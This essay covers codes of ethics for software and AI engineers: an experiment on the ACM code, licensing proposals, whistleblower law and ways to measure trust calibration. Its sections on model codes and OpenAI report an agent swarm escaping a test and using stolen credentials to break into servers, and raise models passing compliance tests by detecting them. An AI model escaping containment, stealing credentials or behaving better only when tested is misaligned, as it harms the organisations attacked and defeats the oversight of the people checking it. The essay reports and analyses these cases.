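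Mittelstadt's comparison may overrate medicine, however. American doctors adopted a national code in 1847, yet from 1932 doctors in the US Public Health Service spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee. According to the Oxford project, medical ethics changed greatly in response to scandals like this one. Medicine's common aims and long history did not protect those men, which suggests that enforcement matters most, along with someone outside the profession who can demand it. Mittelstadt's proposals included licences for developers of high-risk AI.

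### The experiment on the ACM code

ACM intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it is. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

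The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and each read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of the company. The control group, 34 students and 56 professionals, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the backbone was the ACM code. They saw a brief version of the code and could open the full text.

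Everyone then read the same 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma at work, in random order. For each, they chose which of two actions they would take or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues based seven vignettes on questions that programmers had posted online, on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. They adapted the other four from an earlier study of business students. They favoured vignettes on which a small pilot group had disagreed, because a code would make no difference to an easy decision.

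Two vignettes resembled famous scandals. An engineer at the driverless car company Waymo took its code home before leaving for its rival Uber, and Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. The table gives the number of participants who chose the questionable action in each vignette.

| Action | Students shown the code | Students not shown it | Professionals shown the code | Professionals not shown it |
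|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy company data to a personal drive to work at home | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |
| Write software that cheats a test | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, among students or professionals. Excluding the two students who neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company did not change the result. Perhaps the most worrying figure, though unrelated to the code, is that 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the cheating software.

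None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real scandals might influence developers where a code does not. But they could not randomly assign which students had heard of the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

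### What one reading can show

The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared ACM's code with a general appeal to ethics. It detected no additional effect from the code. A third group that read nothing about ethics would have helped to show whether both texts improved people's answers or neither did.

The samples were also small. On a question that splits people evenly, a study of this size could be expected to detect the code's effect only if the code changed the answers of more than a quarter of the professionals, or about a third of the students. On the vignette about users' data, 59 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular answer, compared with 46 per cent of those who did not. Among the students, the figures were 52 and 35 per cent. With 11 vignettes, chance will produce some gaps like these, and the study was too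 small to show whether chance produced these ones. On the vignette about taking data home, the code could hardly have improved the students' answers, since 59 of the 63 chose to stay late at the office instead.

McNamara and colleagues measured only what people said they would do. This weakness does little to support the code, because refusing to cheat is easy in a questionnaire. If reading the code does not improve even these answers, it seems unlikely to improve conduct at work, when a manager is pressing to meet a deadline.

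The experiment left out most of what a profession does with its code. Fewer than half of the participants had heard of ACM before the study. They had no training in the code, no colleagues who expected them to follow it and no penalty for ignoring it. The result is evidence against relying on people to read a published code, but it is weak evidence about a code that people learn over several years and that somebody enforces.

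Research on other occupations suggests that enforcement matters. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no effect. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño reviewed research on unethical choices at work in 2010. They found that having a code made no detectable difference once they took other features of the organisation into account, but that enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Organisations that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, so enforcement may not account for the whole difference.

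More recent work on software has relied on surveys. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) asked 217 practitioners about their ethical concerns, what affects the priority of ethics in their work, and how able they felt to deal with problems. It also repeats the complaint that codes such as ACM's often give little practical guidance. But a survey cannot show whether a code changed anyone's conduct. A better test would be to follow teams before and after their employer began to enforce a code, and examine the software they released.

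### Something to show the boss

A code may be useful even if it changes few minds, because some developers already know that a request is wrong and need help to refuse it. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who had read the ACM code: "Now I know what to tell my boss". The vignettes could not test this because participants did not have to argue with a boss. But the quotation is only an anecdote, from an article by someone who worked on the code.

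A professional society's help can come too late to save an engineer's job, as an older case shows. In 1972 BART, the new rapid transit system in the San Francisco area, fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. Later that year a train failed to stop at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track. The engineers sued. In 1975, three years after the firings, the IEEE, a large professional society for engineers, filed a brief supporting them. It argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public. The parties settled before the court could rule on this argument.

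According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software but told only their managers, not the authorities. A code could have required them to go further, but protecting them from dismissal would have taken a law or an employer willing to limit its own power to fire them. Codes also have a slower benefit through teaching. ACM wants ethics in computing courses from primary school onwards, and students who have discussed Volkswagen in class may at least recognise a similar request if they receive one.

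### Lawyers and accountants who use AI

Some professions can already punish members for misusing AI. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool well enough to use it competently, protect their clients' secrets, check what they file in court, and not bill for hours the tool saved them. The association only advises lawyers; the states license and discipline them.

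In 2023 a Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, filed a motion that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, and blamed an intern. The state's disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He broke existing rules on competence and honesty, so Colorado did not need a special rule about AI to discipline him. Such penalties have not ended the problem. By the end of 2025 a database kept by researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI, although many of the people responsible were representing themselves and had no licence to lose.

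The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, whose code many national accounting bodies adopt, revised the code in 2023 to cover technology. Since December 2024, accountants have had to decide whether it is appropriate to use a system's output before using it. They should consider, for example, whether they or an expert available to them can understand and explain the system. A national body can expel a member who ignores this requirement. In Britain, an expelled accountant can still keep a shop's books but cannot sign a company's audit.

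These bodies have power over people who use AI in licensed work, but not over the people who build it. Crabill had to answer for the cases ChatGPT invented, but the engineers who trained it had no professional body to answer to. The patient with the missed melanoma can report her doctor, but not the scanner's designers, to a medical regulator. CK could not report anyone to a professional regulator, because no licensed professional was involved in her score.

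### Codes written for machines

AI companies now also write codes for their models. Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. The code would require Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways humans can understand, and to count any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) adds that models must not help with chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on these principles. It planned to consult the public, publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide its models from 2027.

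Other companies have similar documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and lists several Claude models among the contributors.

A code written for an AI model has a different function from ACM's code. Programmers who join ACM agree to its code and can resign or campaign to change it, whereas a model is trained by its developer to behave as the code describes. Sanctions such as suspending a licence or shaming a member in front of colleagues can't be applied to a model, but the company can retrain or withdraw it if it misbehaves. A code for a model is therefore closer to a product specification, and a violation is closer to a defect, for which the company should answer. Microsoft's draft prohibits its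 models from evading oversight, but that rule does not cover an engineer who disables the oversight.

The companies also write these documents for their own products, whereas ACM's members work for many different employers. OpenAI's goals for the *Model Spec* include preventing serious harm to users and others, and preserving the company's licence to operate by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm". Both goals are understandable, but a professional code is supposed to set out whether members should put their employer's reputation or the public's safety first when the two conflict.

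Codes for models are at least much easier to test than codes for people. McNamara and colleagues asked 168 people 11 questions once, but an auditor can put thousands of situations to a model and repeat them after every update. *SpecEval* (2025) checks models against their own developers' specifications. It mainly uses the developer's own model as the judge, on the reasoning that a company's specification, its model's answers and its model's judgements should agree. They did not always agree, and compliance varied between developers by up to 20 per cent. Even agreement would not prove much if the model misinterpreted a rule in the same way when answering and when judging. A model could also pass by detecting the test and behaving better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

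Programmers who use AI agents to write software also give the agents rules, in configuration files that the agents read before starting work. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used a language model to find statements related to ethics, then analysed 702 samples themselves. The statements were concrete instructions, which critics find missing from ACM's code. But they mainly concerned the developers, maintainers and community members around a project, while public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. An agent that followed them might therefore have no instructions about the people whom the finished software will score. The study did not test whether agents obeyed the instructions.

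## Whether AI engineers should be a licensed profession

Colorado could suspend the lawyer who filed ChatGPT's invented cases because he needed a licence to practise. Engineers don't need a licence to build a chatbot, but Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks they should. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes a national licence that AI engineers could lose for bad work, with professional standards that they could cite when refusing an employer's orders.

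Sharma's opening example is the rush to build medical AI early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. A later review of 62 models for diagnosing COVID or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use, but hospitals were already using such tools on patients. She blames basic engineering mistakes, such as poor data, and the decision to sell the tools anyway.

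### Who would need a licence

Sharma would require a licence for building commercial AI products. She would exempt academic research and open-source communities because, in her view, they don't serve the public directly, just as a doctor who studies treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. Training a model would require a licence, and a new federal board would decide whether compiling the data or testing the model also needs one.

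The research exemption could leave some of the riskiest work unlicensed. If the people running the internal OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website counted as researchers, they would have needed no licence. The open-source exemption has a similar problem. Sharma suggests that the profession could bar engineers at a company like Meta from openly releasing highly capable models, but that rule would not bind an unlicensed volunteer.

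### Who would write the rules and enforce them

The board would include members of the public as well as engineers. Together with professional associations, it would set technical and ethical standards, which would differ between fields such as medicine and national security. Sharma calls existing standards, including the ACM code, "threadbare" compared with the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on that manual, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public comment. If an AI manual that took as long came out today, work on it would have begun before ChatGPT existed, so AI engineers could hardly wait that long. Sharma expects engineers to update their standards faster than legislators could, but the meticulous standards she wants would also take time to write.

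Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal. Its penalties might range from a fine or compulsory training to the loss of the licence. Sharma suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, in case engineers are reluctant to punish one another.

People could also sue engineers for malpractice. American courts have generally refused to hear such claims against programmers, partly because programmers don't need a licence. Sharma wants engineers to owe a duty to people who are not their clients, such as CK. In return, engineers who followed their profession's accepted practice would have a defence. But if most engineers skipped a safety test, skipping it might count as accepted practice.

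### Refusing an order without resigning

Sharma argues that a licensed engineer could refuse an unsafe order, just as a doctor can refuse a hospital's demand to see twice as many patients if the hurry would lead to malpractice. Employers would have a reason to listen, because they would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance and could be liable themselves. Engineers would keep their licences if they left the company.

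Sharma repeated the argument in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several organisations' systems. Gosier (2026) reports in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* that Sharma had not expected "rogue AI" so soon. Sharma said a profession would let engineers dissent from an order without resigning, and that its association would protect its members. She added that this would take time, because professions develop as their members meet and share what they know.

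American doctors have sued their employers over work they considered unethical, with discouraging results. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to testing a drug on people because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which she feared might cause cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued, citing the Hippocratic oath. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but found that the oath did not clearly forbid the work. Sheila Horn, a doctor employed by the New York Times, said the newspaper dismissed her for refusing to share employees' medical records without their consent. New York's highest court rejected her claim in 2003.

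In 1992, however, the same court had allowed a lawyer, Howard Wieder, to sue the law firm that fired him after he insisted on reporting a colleague's misconduct. The judges reasoned that Wieder and his firm were practising the same profession under the same rules. An AI company is more like the newspaper that employed Horn, since its executives need not be engineers. A licensing law would therefore have to forbid such dismissals explicitly, and the standards would have to be much more specific than an oath to do no harm.

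### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team.

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports what each of them did there and the reasons two of them say they were given:

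- Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. She says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
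- Mikita Balesni had worked with Korbak on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in.

Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three employees for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also deny leaking to a news site concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they fear the company will retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies. Without the company's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

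A right to refuse orders would probably not have saved their jobs, because none of these accounts describes them refusing an order. Korbak's case seems to depend on what a safety researcher may tell an outside auditor. A professional body could have written a rule on this in advance, so that both he and OpenAI knew what was allowed. Its tribunal could also have examined the dispute, if the law let it demand the company's records. A finding in Korbak's favour would have helped his reputation, but a licensing body cannot make a company rehire an engineer.

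The tribunal might also have sided with OpenAI. Doctors and lawyers have strict duties of confidentiality, and a hospital can dismiss a doctor who reads patients' records without good reason. The three also might not have had licences, because Wang managed programmes and the other two might have qualified for Sharma's research exemption.

### What whistleblower law covers

California, where OpenAI is based, has an AI safety law, SB 53, that protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created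 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An older California law protects employees generally, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law.

Neither law clearly protects what Korbak told METR, because METR is not a public authority or a manager at OpenAI. He would have a better case if he had raised a qualifying danger with his managers and could show that doing so contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway. Professional standards could cover dangerous conduct that is still legal, but engineers who reported it would need a law to protect them.

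### Does licensing improve the work?

Nearly a third of American workers need a licence, and Sharma admits that some requirements are hard to defend. Cosmetologists must train, on average, for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. Existing members of an occupation can also use such rules to keep out competitors. Sharma argues that bad examples do not discredit licensing in general, and that even its critics accept it for some work whose quality customers cannot judge.

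Research gives some support to both sides. In 2000 the economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that US Air Force recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more. But Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2020 that deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7 per cent when American states and cities began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century. Introducing a basic requirement may do more good than tightening an existing one. AI engineering has no basic requirement, so a licence might have stopped some of the worst COVID tools. It would probably do less at OpenAI, which already hires highly trained people.

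Sharma thinks that licensing engineers rather than companies would help newcomers, because engineers who left a large company could show investors that they were qualified. They would still have to pay for computing power. She relies partly on a 2015 Supreme Court decision to guard against professional self-interest. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, had told people who were not dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, and the court held that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law. But Sharma wants a federal board rather than a state one, and US antitrust law does not apply to the federal government itself. Her proposal to give practising engineers no more than half the seats may therefore be the more important safeguard.

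Schneier (2024) notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and the ACM opposed licensing the following year. A national licensing exam in software engineering started in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the licence, so engineers had little reason to get one. Even in older branches of engineering, most states let a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence. The closest precedent for an engineer at an AI company may therefore be an unlicensed car designer rather than a doctor.

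### Large teams and code written by AI

Hundreds of people may work on one AI model, so it is hard to say whose licence is at stake when the model causes harm. Sharma draws an answer from the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri later revoked two engineers' licences. Sharma wants whoever gives final approval to an AI product to be similarly responsible for everything from the choice of data to the safety tests.

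A structural engineer can calculate the load a steel rod will bear, but nobody can calculate everything a general-purpose model will do, so an AI engineer's seal could show only that the team had run the required tests and that the results justified release. The seal would still be useful if the engineer could withhold it without losing the job. Without that protection, the engineer would only be someone for the company to blame. Approval would also be needed before testing began, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

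AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies. A licensing board could not punish an AI by taking away its livelihood, but it could hold a licensed engineer responsible for the AI's code, just as licensed engineers already take responsibility for drawings that unlicensed staff prepare under their supervision. Engineering boards punish members who put their seal on plans they have not properly reviewed, and an engineer who directs many AI agents at once cannot read everything they write. A board would have to decide how much of the checking an engineer could leave to automated tests or other AI models.

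### Companies that move abroad

A company that disliked licensing could train its models abroad. Sharma said in her October interview that the United States would not slow AI development unless its rivals did too, and that Chinese laboratories were producing comparably powerful models. This competition would also make Congress reluctant to impose a costly licence.

Congress could instead require a licensed engineer's approval for any model sold in the United States, wherever its makers work. Auditing offers a precedent. Foreign accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges must register with an American regulator and accept its inspections. China resisted for years, but gave the inspectors full access in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. The threat worked because those companies wanted American investors. A threat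 to ban sales of a model would have less force against a developer that gives it away online.

### Professions that fail to discipline their members

Sharma accepts that medical boards, one of the models for her tribunals, often lack the staff and money to do their job. In 2011 the consumer group Public Citizen examined the records of 10,672 American doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to treat patients there. State medical boards had taken no action against 55 per cent of them, though some of these cases may not have justified a state penalty.

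She proposes better funding, more openness and members of the public who have a particular interest in enforcement. These might help, but complaints about AI engineers would be harder to make. A patient often knows that an operation went wrong and can complain about the surgeon, whereas CK could not have named the engineer who designed her credit score. The tribunals would therefore depend mostly on complaints from engineers' colleagues, who have the most to lose by speaking up.

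### What a voluntary certificate shows

Engineers and companies can already seek a voluntary credential. The IEEE Standards Association advertises its programme, *IEEE CertifAIEd*, as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". The programme is open to both professionals and organisations, and its four criteria are transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

A professional's certificate is evidence that the holder knows this ethical framework, but not that they apply it under pressure, and it gives them no right to refuse an order. An organisation's mark is evidence that what the assessors examined met the criteria at the time. The four headings do not include accuracy or security, so a skin scanner with the mark could still miss melanomas, and an AI agent with it could still break into a website.

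The IEEE can refuse a company the mark but cannot stop it from selling its product, and a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply. The public can therefore infer very little from the lack of a mark. A clinic choosing a scanner could still use the mark as a starting point if it asked which version the assessors had examined and whether the company had retrained the model since.

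## How trust calibration is defined and measured

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Doctors who trust a skin scanner too much will send home patients whose melanomas it missed, while those who trust it too little will overrule it when it is right. Psychologists and engineers were studying trust calibration in factories and cockpits long before AI gave medical advice. By "trust" they mostly mean an expectation about performance, which Ryan would not count as trust.

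### Operators and their machines

The psychologist Bonnie Muir asked whether theories of trust between people could explain how operators treat machines. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), she published a model in 1987 for calibrating people's trust in computerised decision aids. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports how she and Neville Moray then tested her ideas in a simulated milk-pasteurising plant, where operators could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even when the plant's output did not suffer, and distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component. This reaction can be reasonable,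 because an operator can't always know that a harmless fault will stay harmless.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied the terms that most later researchers use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, as when an operator stops monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, often because of false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who ignore how rare the danger is.

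Suppose a warning light detects 99 per cent of faults and also comes on in 1 per cent of the hours when there is no fault. If a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, then over 100,000 hours the light will come on correctly 99 times and wrongly 999 times. An operator who always ignores the light will be right about ten out of every eleven times it comes on, but will miss all 99 faults it detects.

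Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate work without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine cannot. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's poor judgement may stem from a designer's or manager's decision.

### Lee and See's model

By 2004 there were many experiments on trust in automation, and their results seemed to conflict. Lee and See (2004) tried to reconcile them in *Trust in automation*. They also considered real cases. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

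Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent", whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual is uncertain and vulnerable. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of depending on someone. Lee and See place it earlier in a sequence in which beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour. A doctor may believe that a scanner is accurate, feel comfortable depending on it and intend to use it, but then run out of time. Her trust has not changed, even though she did not rely on the scanner.

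Three kinds of information can support this attitude. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as intended. A doctor judging the skin scanner might look at the share of melanomas it finds (performance), whether it responds to the mole or to surgical ink on the skin around it (process), and whether the company designed it to replace a specialist or only to decide which patients should see one first (purpose).

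Lee and See link these to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in colleagues. They also cite research suggesting that trust based on only one kind of information is fragile. If a doctor knows only a scanner's record, a few bad results may destroy her trust. If she also knows that it is less accurate on blurred photographs, she can retake the photograph instead.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

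Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. They use "distrust" to mean only this shortfall, whereas for Katherine Hawley it implied that someone had failed to keep a commitment.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse automation. If three scanners are right in 65, 80 and 95 per cent of cases, a doctor who expects each to be right in 80 per cent is correct on average. But her trust has no resolution, so she would gain nothing from being able to choose between them.

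Specificity is whether trust distinguishes between the parts of a system and keeps up with changes in it. Functional specificity means trusting each function or mode according to how well it works. Muir and Moray's operators did not fully do this. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system's capability changes, for instance after a software update.

Trust that is calibrated overall can also be miscalibrated for some groups of patients. Suppose a scanner is right for 95 per cent of patients with pale skin and 70 per cent of those with dark skin, and four-fifths of a clinic's patients have pale skin. Its overall accuracy there is 90 per cent. A doctor who expects 90 per cent accuracy for everyone has perfectly calibrated trust in the scanner overall, but she overtrusts it by 20 percentage points for patients with dark skin.

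### Trust, behaviour and reliability

To find out whether trust leads doctors to use a scanner well, researchers need to know how much the doctors trust it, what they do with its advice and how often it is right. Studies have confused these three things from early on. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration as the relation between people's reliance on a system and the system's reliability. In the same year, John Lee and Neville Moray defined it as the match between trust and capability. The difference matters because Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

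People can also rely on a system for reasons other than trust. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, examined operators' confidence in their own manual control alongside their trust in automatic controllers. A junior doctor may accept a scanner's result because she trusts her own judgment even less. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that some people have to rely on systems they do not trust.

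When researchers measure trust calibration, they most often leave out the system's reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They excluded any study that compared people's trust with and without an explanation but had no information about the system's ability. If an explanation makes people trust a scanner more, calibration improves only if they trusted it too little before. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, so they provide little evidence about busy clinics.

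Some researchers ask people to judge their own calibration. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that a direct test of calibration needs independent evidence of a system's performance. The study had no such evidence, so it measured whether people thought their trust matched the system. But people who overtrust a system will usually think their trust is about right, or they would trust it less. *Trust in automated vehicles* defends judging whether trust matches the system over measuring it, arguing that a judgement gives more insight into how, why and when people use automation. One of its examples of poor calibration is distrust of an automated vehicle that drives safely and legally, but someone still has to establish that the vehicle drives safely.

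### Asking people how much they trust

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. In one well-known scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Some statements concern the system's performance, such as whether it is reliable, while others concern something like its character, such as whether it is deceptive. Someone who denies that a skin scanner is deceptive may only mean that the concept doesn't apply to scanners.

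A questionnaire can detect doubts that never affect what people do, which is useful to a designer. But a score of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 80 per cent, so it cannot show that someone trusts a system too much. Researchers can check whether people give the more reliable of two systems a higher score, but this tests the resolution of their trust more than its calibration. They could also ask people how many of a system's next 100 answers will be right. That estimate can be compared with the system's accuracy, but it measures a belief about performance instead of an attitude.

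Answers to questionnaires also predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI system were more likely to follow its advice (r = 0.425), but their answers accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. General attitudes can be even poorer guides to behaviour. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for the others.

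### Counting agreements and switches

Other researchers watch what people do. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, each examine the same 100 moles and judge which are melanomas. They then see the scanner's results and give their final answers, and biopsies show which answers were right. Their first answers are identical, and both doctors keep them whenever the scanner's result matches.

| Before the doctor sees the advice | Cases | Ana's correct final answers | Ben's correct final answers |
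|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and scanner both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the scanner right | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Only the doctor right | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 81 |

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the scanner's. Ana's is 89 per cent and Ben's is 95. These figures overstate how much both doctors depend on the scanner, because a doctor who never looked at its verdicts would still agree with it in 68 cases, the 60 where both are right and the 8 where both are wrong.

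The switching rate avoids this problem by counting only the 32 cases in which the doctor and the scanner initially disagreed. Ana switched to the scanner's answer in 21 of them (66 per cent) and Ben in 27 (84 per cent). Ben was more willing to follow the scanner, but the switching rate does not show whether he was right to do so. Raees and Papangelis's review of research on appropriate reliance therefore left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

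To count how often people change their answers after seeing advice, researchers have to ask for an answer before showing it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. It may change the behaviour it measures, because a doctor who has already given an answer may think harder about the case, or be more reluctant to change her mind, than one who sees the advice first.

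### The two ratios

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that account for who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

- RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which only the AI was right
- RSR = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which only the person was right

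Ana's RAIR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, and her RSR is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50. Ben's are 0.90 and 0.25. A low RAIR is a sign of underreliance and a low RSR is a sign of overreliance, so Ana rejects good advice more often than Ben, and Ben accepts bad advice more often than Ana. Their final scores follow from the ratios:

Correct answers = 60 + (20 × RAIR) + (12 × RSR)

Ana and Ben each get 81 of 100 cases right. A doctor who always followed the scanner would get 80, and one who never followed it would get 72. A doctor who picked the right answer whenever either they or the scanner had it would get 92, because both are wrong in the other 8 cases. Ana and Ben each get only one more case right than the scanner alone, and 11 fewer than the possible 92.

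Raees and Papangelis quote a definition of appropriate reliance as "humans' ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on it. By this standard, Ana relies on the scanner more appropriately than Ben does. When she and the scanner disagree, she switches to its answer in 75 per cent of the cases where it is right and 50 per cent of those where it is wrong, a difference of 25 percentage points. Ben switches in 90 and 75 per cent of these cases, a difference of 15 points. He still gets the same score as Ana because the scanner is right in 20 of the 32 disagreements, so switching to its answer is usually correct.

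With a worse scanner, that habit would leave both doctors less accurate than ignoring it would. Suppose only the doctor were right in 20 cases and only the scanner in 12, and both doctors kept the same ratios. Ana would get 79 cases right and Ben about 76, but each would get 80 by ignoring the scanner.

An overall score can hide whether people have become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that this ability had improved. RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

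### Where the numbers run out

A doctor's trust in a scanner that is right 80 per cent of the time is well calibrated if she expects it to be wrong in one case out of five. This does not mean she should reject one verdict out of five, unless she has some way to tell which ones are wrong. If she is right 72 per cent of the time on her own, always following the scanner would give her 80 correct answers in 100 cases on average. Following it in 80 cases chosen at random and using her own judgement in the other 20 would give her 78.4.

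*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing trust, reliance and capability as percentages. It uses a game in which people can hand over any share of a sorting task to a robot that can handle 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces. However, the share that matches the robot's capability may not be the one that wins the most points.

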